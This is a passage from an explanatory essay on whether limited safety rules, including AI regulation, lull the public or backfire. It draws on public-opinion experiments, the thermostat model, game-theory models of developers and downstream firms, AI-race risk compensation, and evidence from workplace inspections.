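European governments have used similar rules for essential services. The EU's 2016 directive on network and information security, known as NIS, required operators in sectors such as energy, transport and water to manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents. Britain introduced its version in 2018, and the government's first review, in 2020, found that operators were taking action but that it was too early to judge the long-term effect. The European Commission's review found that the directive covered too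 few sectors and that countries applied it unevenly, and in 2022 the EU replaced it with a wider one. In this case officials still noticed what a partial rule left out, though the wider law is not evidence that networks became safer.

No study has compared a checklist, a disclosure rule and a duty to find risks at similar firms, so we can't rank them by results, but they suit different situations. A checklist works best when the dangers are well known and many firms lack basic protection, because it gives inexperienced firms steps to follow and auditors can easily verify them. The hospital studies suggest that a checklist adds little at firms that already have good security, and an outdated one can hold them back.

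Disclosure doesn't require officials to know the dangers in advance. This makes it useful for new technologies and is one reason to apply it to AI incidents. But it mostly works after the harm has happened, and because a firm can report only what it detects, one that fears publicity may prefer not to look hard. Some state laws also excuse firms from notifying anyone if the lost data was encrypted, which can steer firms towards encryption and away from other protections.

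A duty to find risks directly requires vigilance, and it can cover dangers that no legislator has thought of. It is also the easiest of these rules to satisfy with paperwork alone, because an official needs considerable expertise to tell a thorough risk analysis from a superficial one. If a firm is fined for every weakness it discovers, it will learn to discover fewer. The grid expert in the study by Stevens and colleagues proposed ending fines for problems that companies report themselves and giving credit to those that share what they find.

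## Does a modest measure weaken support for a stronger one?

The EU replaced its first network-security directive with a wider one after six years, which was possible only because enough governments still wanted more regulation. Critics who fear crowding out think this is unusual, because they expect voters and legislators to consider the issue settled once a modest measure passes.

A modest measure could weaken support for a stronger one if people conclude that somebody is already handling the problem and further action is unnecessary. It could also strengthen support if people conclude that the problem is real and affordable to solve.

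A modest law may be worth passing even if it weakens support for a stricter one. Suppose a strict law would prevent 60 injuries a year and a modest law would prevent 10. Without the modest law, the strict one has a 50% chance of passing, so it would prevent 30 injuries a year on average. If the modest law passes first, it prevents 10 for certain, and a strict law could later prevent 50 more. Passing the modest law first therefore prevents more injuries on average unless it cuts the strict law's chance of passing below 40%. If the modest law would prevent only two injuries a year, that threshold rises to about 48%.

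### When companies act first

The most direct experiments concern companies that regulate themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms can prevent strict laws by taking modest steps of their own. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all groups that press for environmental rules. The activists were affiliates of Audubon, an American bird-conservation organisation.

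The experiments covered six environmental issues, such as whether the government should ban plastic packaging for food and drinks. Participants read about voluntary action by firms in an industry, then said how strongly they supported strict government rules. Malhotra and colleagues varied how many firms acted.

Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

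People who changed their minds may have been right to, because a strict law has less left to achieve if every firm has already cut its pollution somewhat. But a modest programme may leave most of the problem in place, and people may have responded more to the fact that firms were acting than to how much those firms achieved. To show that this was a mistake, we would need to know how much of the problem the programmes solved.

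If voluntary action reassures people less when some firms stay out, a rule that openly leaves out many firms may also reduce demand for stronger regulation less than one that binds them all. A rule that binds every firm but deals with only one hazard looks more like modest action by a whole industry. By this reasoning, leaving out hazards is more likely to weaken demand than leaving out firms, at least if people can see which firms are missing.

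However, these experiments tested hypothetical, voluntary measures rather than laws. A law may reassure people more than a promise, because firms can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But a law can also create an agency that looks for further problems and asks for more powers. Some first laws have been strengthened later, while others have stayed weak. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the effects of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies than to the effects of an AI law.

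Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that corporate action can also increase support for legislation. In two studies, they tested whether people became more or less willing to make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free egg production compulsory after companies announced that they were adopting them. The effect depended on people's political orientation.

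The two sets of findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already agreed to do. If a large company can sell only cage-free eggs and stay in business, that is evidence that a law requiring them would be affordable. Malhotra and colleagues were interested in modest action that heads off a much stricter law. When a company makes a small change, that is little evidence that a much bigger change would be affordable. If this explanation is right, a modest measure should build support for a law that extends the same requirement to more firms, and build less support for a law that requires something much harder. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

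### Nudges and carbon taxes

Governments can also offer a modest measure themselves, such as a nudge, which changes the way a choice is presented without forbidding anything or adding much cost. For example, an electricity company can put customers on a renewable-energy plan unless they opt out. A carbon tax would cut emissions far more, but it raises prices, so voters may welcome a cheaper alternative.

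Three behavioural scientists tested this in six experiments. Some participants decided only whether to introduce a tax. Others could also choose a nudge, instead of the tax or alongside it. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the nudge first. The table shows the share of participants who supported the tax, whether or not they also chose the nudge.

| Stronger policy and nudge | Support without the nudge, or with the tax first | Support with the nudge available, or with the nudge first | Statistically significant fall? |
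|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, green-energy nudge | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Same choice, larger sample | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax described as costly, green-energy nudge | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax described as costly, pension nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
| Carbon tax, with order varied | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Higher social security tax, with order varied | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |

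A green-energy nudge reduced support for a carbon tax, but a nudge to save for retirement did not, which suggests that people weren't simply reluctant to choose two policies at once. Asking about the tax first also had no effect on support for the green-energy nudge. The policy graduates supported the tax less if they had considered the green-energy nudge first, even though more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

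The participants seem to have overestimated how effective the nudge was. In the first experiment they rated it about as effective as the carbon tax, and the policy graduates rated it slightly more effective. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. But when the experimenters explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax was 72% even among people who considered the nudge first. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80%.

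This looks like the lulling effect in politics, since people supported the strong measure less partly because they overestimated the weak one. It suggests an easy remedy, similar to the "TRUE" stamps that stopped people from trusting unmarked headlines. Legislators who pass a narrow law could say plainly how much of the problem it leaves unsolved. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than it looks, though, because the original fall from 70% to 60% was not quite statistically significant.

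Cost may also have played a part. Support for the tax recovered to 73% when the experimenters pointed out that the government could use the money to lower other taxes. If people settle for a nudge to avoid paying a tax, AI safety rules should be less prone to crowding out, because their direct costs fall on a few companies. But in one of the earlier experiments, the nudge reduced support by about 8 points when the experimenters described the carbon tax as more painful, and by roughly the same amount when they described it more gently. So we can't be confident that cheaper policies are less prone to crowding out.

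### Small requests before large ones

The more hopeful prediction is that a legislature that has passed a narrow safety law might find it easier to pass a broad one. This resembles the foot-in-the-door sales technique, in which someone who wants a large favour first asks for a small one. People who agree to the small favour may come to see themselves as supporters of the cause, and so find the large one harder to refuse.

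Beaman and co-authors reviewed the research in 1983 and found that making a small request first increases agreement to a larger one, but only slightly. Another review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the correlation between making the small request first and getting agreement to the larger one was 0.17. In an experiment where half the participants agree overall, about 58% would agree after a small request and 42% without one. That gap is large enough to matter in a close vote. The same review found that the technique works only for causes that benefit others, and that its effect depends on whether people get an incentive for granting the first request.

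Most voters who live under a modest law never agreed to it themselves, so they have no earlier promise to live up to. The technique is therefore a better model for legislators who voted for the first law. Even among them, a legislator who supported a narrow AI law in exchange for help with another bill may not feel committed to AI safety.

The nudge experiments are a more relevant test, because participants who considered the nudge first could accept a small policy before deciding on a large one. Support for the tax fell by 18 points in the general sample and 17 among the policy graduates, though it should have risen if agreeing to the nudge had made participants feel committed to the cause. If they did feel some commitment, their belief that the nudge would handle the problem outweighed it.

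### The public as a thermostat

Experiments show how people react within minutes of reading about a policy. To see what happens over years, political scientists compare opinion polls with what governments do. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public's demand for more policy is the gap between what it wants and what it has:

*R = P\* − P*

Here *P\** is the level of policy that the public prefers, *P* is the current level, and *R* is the demand for more. When the government does more, the gap between *P\** and *P* shrinks and the public asks for less, as a thermostat turns off the heat once a room is warm enough. If *P* rises above *P\**, *R* becomes negative and the public wants the government to cut back.

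Suppose people want AI safety rules at a strictness of 80 on a scale of 100, and the current rules are at 50. Their demand for more is 30. If a modest law raises the strictness to 60, that demand falls to 20. A poll would show less demand for further regulation, even though people have not become complacent and still want a strictness of 80.

The same equation can represent the two predictions at the start of this section. If people mistakenly think the new law has raised strictness to 75, their demand will fall to 5, and they have been lulled. If debate over the law convinces them that AI is more dangerous than they thought, *P\** might rise from 80 to 95. Demand would then be 35, higher than before the law. A fall in demand is therefore evidence of lulling only if it is larger than the real progress would produce.

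Wlezien tested the model on American government spending. Since 1973, a national survey has asked people whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. For each year, Wlezien subtracted the percentage who answered "too much" from the percentage who answered "too little". He then compared changes in this figure with changes in the money Congress approved. For defence, and across the five social programmes, demand for more spending fell when Congress approved more and rose when it approved less.

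Wlezien couldn't observe preferences directly, so he had to find substitutes for *P\**. For defence, he used how much Americans said they disliked the Soviet Union, reasoning that people want a stronger army when they feel more threatened. This measure is rough, but without something like it, a rise in the threat could hide the effect of a rise in spending.

More recent work confirms that the public's preferred level of a policy can rise while the government does more. *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending* (Wlezien and Soroka, 2019) reports that American welfare spending grew over time while demand for further increases stayed roughly flat. Since the public responds to welfare spending as the thermostat model predicts, something else must have been raising its preferred level. A government can therefore expand a policy for years without exhausting demand for more.

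#### Does the thermostat work for safety laws?

People can respond to a policy only if they notice it. Wlezien expected the model to hold where policy is clear and prominent in the news, and thought the public might not respond at all where it is neither. Soroka and Wlezien have since found that newspapers and television give a good signal of which way national policy is moving, as they explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). They also found that the public as a whole, including people who don't follow politics closely, picks up this signal.

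Spending is unusually easy to follow because it can be expressed as a single number. But *Immigration as a thermostat?*, which covers Western Europe from 1980 to 2017, found that demand also responds when governments change immigration policy. Most safety laws, however, get much less attention than immigration.

The model may also fit partisan issues better than nonpartisan ones. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, it applies to issues where people expect different policies depending on which party governs. On nonpartisan issues, a change of government gives people no reason to adjust their demands. If AI safety stays nonpartisan, the public may not respond to new AI laws the way it responds to spending.

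Wlezien found that support for spending on cities, education, the environment, health and welfare tended to rise and fall together. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) notes that researchers still don't know why. People may be responding to a general sense that the government is doing more, without following each programme. Wlezien suggested that responses would be less specific where people know less about particular programmes.

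If that happens with safety laws, a rule on one hazard could reduce demand for rules on hazards it doesn't cover. The pension nudge offers some evidence against this, because it had no effect on support for a carbon tax. But participants in that experiment had just read about both policies and could easily see that they were unrelated. Two AI rules may be harder to tell apart. Someone who hears only that the government has "passed an AI law" could reasonably assume it covers deepfakes, job losses and cyberattacks.

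### Demand for AI regulation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in every country agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, the UK and the US, and weakest in India and South Africa.

Lundgren and Tallberg also showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They had a weaker preference for government rules over self-regulation by technology companies. But they also rated self-regulation above the midpoint of the scale, and Brazilians slightly preferred it. The effect that Malhotra and colleagues found is therefore still possible, because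 people who don't mind self-regulation may accept it as a substitute for a law.

Comparing these countries is not a good test of the thermostat. Germans, who already had the EU's AI Act, were somewhat less supportive of regulation than Americans, who had no comparable national law, as the thermostat would predict. But Brazilians were also less supportive than Americans, and support was among the highest in China, where the state already plays a large part in managing AI risks. The survey question was also whether AI needs regulation, not whether it needs more than it has, so someone who thinks the existing rules are right should still agree.

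A German government survey came closer to the right question. In June 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, interviewers asked 1,506 people whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the EU's planned rules were too strict, appropriate or not strict enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used a statistical model to estimate how the answers were related.

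| View of the EU's planned rules | Share of people with this view | Support for legal requirements | Strongly agree that AI may become uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% | 60% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% | 29% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% | 31% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% | 41% |

People who thought the planned AI rules were adequate supported legal requirements for AI almost as much as people who thought the rules were too weak. But the planned rules are themselves legal requirements, so people who approve of them would naturally support legal requirements, and might still oppose anything stricter. The similar support is therefore weak evidence that satisfaction with a rule doesn't reduce demand for stricter ones.

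The last column is more suggestive. People who thought the rules were appropriate were about half as likely to have a strong fear of losing control of AI as people who thought the rules were too weak. The rules may have reassured them, as the lulling hypothesis predicts. But people who never feared AI much would also be satisfied with milder rules. We can't tell which came first from a survey taken at one time, but the second explanation seems more plausible here, since only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans.

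That low awareness also limits how much any AI law can change public opinion, because people who don't know a law exists can't become complacent or ask for more because of it. A law's effect may depend less on its provisions than on whether journalists and politicians describe it as a first step or a solution.

Trust may also affect support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses American survey data from 2023, found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both mild and strict AI regulation, while people who trusted AI more may have been less supportive. A successful first law could therefore increase demand for further regulation by showing that the government can regulate AI competently, or reduce it by making AI seem trustworthy. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for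 regulation in the seven countries they surveyed, and neither survey shows what happens when trust changes.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI law already in force makes people want more regulation or less. The closest evidence comes from studies of voluntary programmes, nudges and hypothetical proposals, so any claim that a real AI law has made the public more or less watchful goes beyond what researchers have shown.

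### Does one AI danger distract from another?

Experiments have tested a related concern, raised by some critics, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. If they are right, a law aimed only at catastrophic risks might draw attention away from the harms it leaves out.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, or how serious they would be.

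The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. All groups rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely.

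One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they tested. When they repeated the measurement in the larger third experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was also not significant, so the earlier fall was probably due to chance.

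This is good evidence that people can worry about more than one AI danger at a time. But the participants read headlines that gave them a reason to worry about a danger, whereas a law against that danger could give them a reason to stop worrying. The experiments are therefore more informative about the public debate before a law than about the reassurance that may follow it.

People can also rate two dangers as serious without giving anything up, while a legislature has limited time and an agency has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A committee that spends a year on catastrophic risks may have no time for a bill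 on biased hiring software, even if every member is worried about both.

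## Can a weak rule reduce safety even if nobody becomes complacent?

A weak rule can make a product less safe even when everyone understands both the danger and the rule. This can happen when two firms share the work of making the product safe. If the law requires the second firm to meet a certain standard, the first can do less and leave the second to make up the difference.

Firms often divide AI development this way. One company trains a general-purpose model, and others adapt it for uses such as medical screening or legal research. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to work out how both kinds of firm would respond to a safety rule.

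### Two firms, one product

In the simplest version of their model, a developer brings a product to safety level *b₀*. A specialist then raises it to *b₁* and sells it. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r* × *b₁*. The developer gets a fraction *d* of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Each pays for its own safety work:

*developer's payoff = d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²*

*specialist's payoff = (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²*

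The squares mean that each further step in safety costs more than the last. A rule can set a minimum for *b₀*, for *b₁* or for both. Either firm can drop out if it would lose money, and then neither earns anything.

Suppose *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* are all 1 and the firms split revenue equally. The developer moves first, so it has to predict what the specialist will do. An extra unit of safety brings the specialist 0.5 in revenue and costs it 2 × (*b₁* − *b₀*), so the specialist stops after adding 0.25, whatever level the developer chose. The developer also earns 0.5 for each unit it adds, at a cost of 2 × *b₀*, so it stops at 0.25 too. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

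Now a law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.38. The product already exceeds that, at 0.50, but the law changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Previously the specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and now it must go on to 0.38. The developer would then receive half of 0.38, or 0.19, and spend nothing. That is slightly more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so the developer stops investing in safety and the finished product falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

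This comes at the specialist's expense. The specialist also receives 0.19, but it spends 0.38², or about 0.144, and keeps only 0.046. It stays in the market because it would earn nothing by leaving.

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the specialist alone makes the product less safe. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer earns more by continuing to invest. Safety falls most near the bottom of the range. A minimum of 0.38 lowers it by 0.12, while a minimum of 0.49 lowers it by only 0.01. A legislature could easily choose a minimum in this range if it set the standard somewhat below current practice to avoid burdening anyone.

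The same formulas give the results of other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, *b₀* | Final level, *b₁* | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.35 on the developer | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.178 | 0.238 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

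A strict rule on the specialist alone doubles the product's safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in the market and takes all the profit. Any further cost would drive the specialist out.

With minimums of 0.5 and 1, the product is just as safe and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Each receives 0.5 and spends 0.5², which leaves 0.25. They could not have reached this outcome through an informal agreement, because if the developer had raised safety to 0.5 on trust, the specialist would have stopped at 0.75 and earned 0.3125, leaving the developer with 0.125. The rule lets each firm rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why firms sometimes call for regulation of their own industry.

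### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak minimum on the specialist that backfires, provided that costs rise with the square of the work and both firms get a share of the revenue. If the minimum is just below the existing level of safety, the developer can cut its own work noticeably while the final level, and therefore its revenue, hardly falls. But not every weak minimum backfires. If the developer received only 10% of the revenue, it would do little safety work to begin with, and the range of harmful minimums would shrink to between 0.475 and 0.50.

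In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that a weak rule can still backfire if the firms would invest in both without regulation. This holds whether work on one makes work on the other cheaper, leaves its cost unchanged, or raises its cost up to a limit. In simulations for the first version, the developer responded to a rule on the specialist by investing only in performance and leaving safety to the specialist.

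These results assume that the specialist can do whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, since a health company can test and correct its answers. It is less plausible for an AI model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, because a company that only adapts the model may be unable to remove that ability. The results also assume that safety is a single number and that the regulator strictly punishes any firm that falls short. A law that only makes firms publish information would not guarantee the developer that someone else will do the work.

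### Rules that bind the developer

Most frontier AI rules bind the company that develops the general-purpose model. Laufer and colleagues find that rules on that company alone do not reduce safety, because no later firm has a legal duty that the developer can exploit. If the developer must contribute at least 0.35 to safety, the specialist still adds its usual 0.25, and the product's total safety is 0.60. A minimum below 0.25 has no effect, because the developer would do that much anyway.

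If only the developer is regulated in the worked example, the finished product's safety can't exceed about 0.93, because the developer drops out when its minimum safety level is set above about 0.68. Regulating both firms can raise safety further.

A frontier AI rule may also operate alongside other rules. A hospital or bank that adapts a general-purpose model may have to meet safety standards of its own, and Laufer and colleagues find that rules on both the developer and the specialist can still backfire if the specialist bears most of the burden. Suppose the specialist must reach 0.38 and the developer 0.04. The developer will do only the required 0.04, because it then earns 0.188, still slightly more than 0.1875.

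However, if the developer's minimum is above 0.05, the developer no longer gains by cutting back and returns to 0.25. A minimum of 0.25 prevents backfiring whatever standard the specialist faces. So even an upstream rule that only requires what developers already do can stop them from doing less when a downstream rule is introduced.

### A market where weak rules don't backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a more detailed model. It describes a market in which several competing firms pay one provider for access to its language model, and the firms bear the cost when something goes wrong. For example, a travel agency might lose customers after its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Minimum standards never reduced total safety investment in this market, whether they applied to the provider or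 to the firms.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the simple cost formula that Laufer and colleagues used, and to their not directly modelling competition between specialists or the bargaining process. The two set-ups suggest more specific reasons. In Tsoy's market, a firm that does its own safety work brings the product up to the same total level however little the provider has done, so a minimum below that level gives the provider no new reason to cut back. In the earlier example, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 if the developer had done nothing, so a rule forcing the specialist up to 0.38 made doing nothing more profitable for the developer.

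Whether a weak rule backfires also depends on when payment is set. In Tsoy's model, firms negotiate fees after the provider has chosen how much to invest in safety, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers has to charge them less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the revenue split is set beforehand. Weak downstream rules are therefore more likely to backfire where customers can't easily negotiate a lower price for a less safe model.

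When a rule makes Tsoy's provider do more, the firms become less vigilant and do less of their own safety work, but total safety work doesn't fall. Tsoy also finds that without a rule, the provider may invest too little because it can't charge customers for the full benefit they get. A moderate standard for the provider can therefore raise the industry's total profits, but one that is too strict might make the provider leave the market.

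Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so we can learn little from this model about the most severe harms. Nobody appears to have tested either model against the behaviour of real AI companies, so we don't know how often the conditions for backfiring occur. Until we do, the result is best treated as a warning about how to divide duties between firms.

### When safer methods lead to riskier systems

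A developer can also respond to better safety methods by building a more dangerous system, much as drivers with better brakes may go faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues modelled this choice as a safety-performance trade-off (SPT), in which each company can make its system more capable by accepting a higher chance of disaster. If a new method makes systems safer at every level of capability, companies may give up some of that added safety to build something more capable. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version of the model with Trager, explains the results in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

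Suppose two companies are building systems with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method would cut that to 5%. If they respond by building more capable systems with an 8% chance, they lose three of the five percentage points of risk reduction, an offset of 60%. This is more likely for competing companies than for a driver on an empty road, because a company that keeps the whole gain as safety may lose to a rival that trades some of it for capability.

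The offset depends on how much more performance a company can get by taking more risk. Some companies may already have pushed performance so far that increasing it further would be too expensive. They can't use a safer method to build something more capable, so the method just reduces the risk. Small safety improvements may therefore help most when companies are reckless. More careful companies have held back some performance for safety, and a small improvement may lead them to stop holding back. With these companies, only large improvements are sure to help.

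Modeling Cooperation notes that in some versions of the model, a safety improvement raises total risk. This happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins the race. The group considers this outcome "highly unlikely" in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, found that total risk can rise under different assumptions. In its model, two countries race to use a new military technology, and one is ahead. In each period, a country can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A country that learns enough can eventually win without any risk of disaster. In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster that harms both countries.

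If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it, both countries wait while one is ahead, and both use the weaker version if the other catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. With the paper's other settings, cutting the chance per use from 22% to 16% therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Even if safety research cuts the chance per use to 5%, the lowest value the example allows, the race ends in disaster just over 5% of the time, which is still more often than at 22%.

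The jump is sharp partly because the countries choose between only a few options, so a small change can make them switch from waiting to acting. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when there are more than two competitors and when a disaster harms only the country that caused it. They also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk when rivals are more hostile, because hostile rivals may already be using their most dangerous technology.

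Both models concern better safety technology, but they also matter for partial regulation, because a rule that requires companies to adopt a safety method leaves them free to use the gain in safety to build something more capable. A limit on how dangerous the finished system can be would prevent this, if regulators could measure the danger. Modeling Cooperation lists a lack of regulation among the conditions that make this kind of risk compensation more likely.

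Newer work supports parts of this reasoning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. This fits the idea that making a technology somewhat safer can remove a reason for restraint, though this result is also theoretical.

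*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. In each round, participants could take a safe action that moved them forward one step or an unsafe action that moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. They were more likely to choose the unsafe action if their opponent had just done so. A taste for risk did not fully explain their choices, and fear of falling behind also contributed. The experiment is good evidence that rivalry can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but real AI developers may behave differently because they work in organisations and can harm people outside the race.

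## When does a limited rule build the capacity to find further risks?

In practice, a rule usually comes with an agency that hires people, collects records and may go back to the legislature with what it has found. Game-theory models instead treat a weak rule as fixed, with the legislature setting a standard and firms responding to it.

### From one rule to the next

A limited rule builds this capacity most directly through staff. An agency needs chemists to enforce a rule on chemicals, and chemists who spend years visiting factories are likely to notice dangers that the rule doesn't cover.

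Records can also reveal dangers that nobody was looking for. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring plants that use large quantities of hazardous chemicals to plan for accidents and report any that occur. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. According to Speir, in *Leveraging the Private Sector*, the analysis found that a plant is more likely to have an accident if its parent company has a lot of debt relative to its equity. The rule doesn't address debt, but inspectors who can't visit every plant could now use this finding to decide which to visit first.

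Some dangers never appear in the records, and an agency learns about them only if an insider speaks up. A rule can give insiders a way to do so. In the United States, for example, a worker can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which may then inspect the workplace. The law also forbids employers to punish workers for complaining. Even without such protection, a rule makes it easier for insiders to speak up, because they can tell a manager that the law requires a test instead of arguing that the company ought to run one.

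A rule can also create supporters for itself. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that will decide its future. E. E. Schattschneider described it in 1935 in a study of how American tariffs created industries that depended on them and lobbied to keep them. A safety rule can gain supporters among the staff who enforce it, the people who use its data, and firms that have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper rivals to escape it.

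The Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of the toxic chemicals that American factories release, is a good example. When Congress was considering it in the mid-1980s, neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest. Publishing information seemed weak compared with limits on pollution, and the EPA already had too much paperwork. By 1996 the EPA was praising the list as one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting public health, and its apparent success had helped persuade some states to pass broader disclosure laws.

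Policy feedback can also work against a rule, since the firms that bear its costs have a reason to organise too. The capacity to find risks is useful only if officials act on what they find, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors largely failed to do so.

### Do inspectors make workplaces safer?

The best causal evidence concerns whether enforcement makes firms safer at all. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26% relative to the comparison group. The study found no change in sales, employment or firm survival.

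The US Department of Labor rates this evidence as moderate in a review with the same title. The researchers didn't have the list that California drew the names from, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces on the list.

A later federal trial avoided the first problem. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces that entered a lottery for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Inspections reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. It may understate the effect, because 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery had an inspection within the next three years. An inspection cost about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, OSHA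 spent about $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

The effect is probably modest, and the federal trial is the better guide to its size. Both studies also help test whether rules make firms careless about hazards they don't cover, because they counted injuries whether or not a safety rule covered the cause. If inspected firms had become much more careless about uncovered hazards, the extra injuries would have reduced or reversed the measured benefit.

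### One press release, many workplaces

Inspectors can't visit most workplaces. In 2016 federal and state agencies carried out 75,000 inspections among 8 million workplaces. At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected less than once a century.

In 2009 OSHA found a way to reach more of them. It told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If workplaces near the first then improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason.

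At workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, later inspections found 1.7 fewer violations, a fall of 73%. Serious accidents also became less common. By comparison, an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, according to earlier research cited in a draft of the article (Johnson 2017).

The published article equates one press release with 210 inspections, while the draft put the figure at 40 or more. Both versions report the same 73% fall, so the conversion into inspections is much less certain than the fall itself.

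The improvement occurred only where unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary for general readers. The most likely reason is that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they have some bargaining power. This is indirect evidence that legal protection matters, since it suggests information does little good when insiders can't safely use it. But unions do much more than protect people who complain, so we can't tell how much a whistleblower law alone would achieve.

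The neighbouring workplaces were already subject to OSHA's rules, so these results don't show that care spread to firms or hazards outside the law. But OSHA did find a new use for its existing resources. It needed no new law to issue press releases, though it could not have written them without inspectors, records of violations and the power to impose fines.

### Who pays the auditor?

Compulsory records are of little use if they are false. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator came to trust the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

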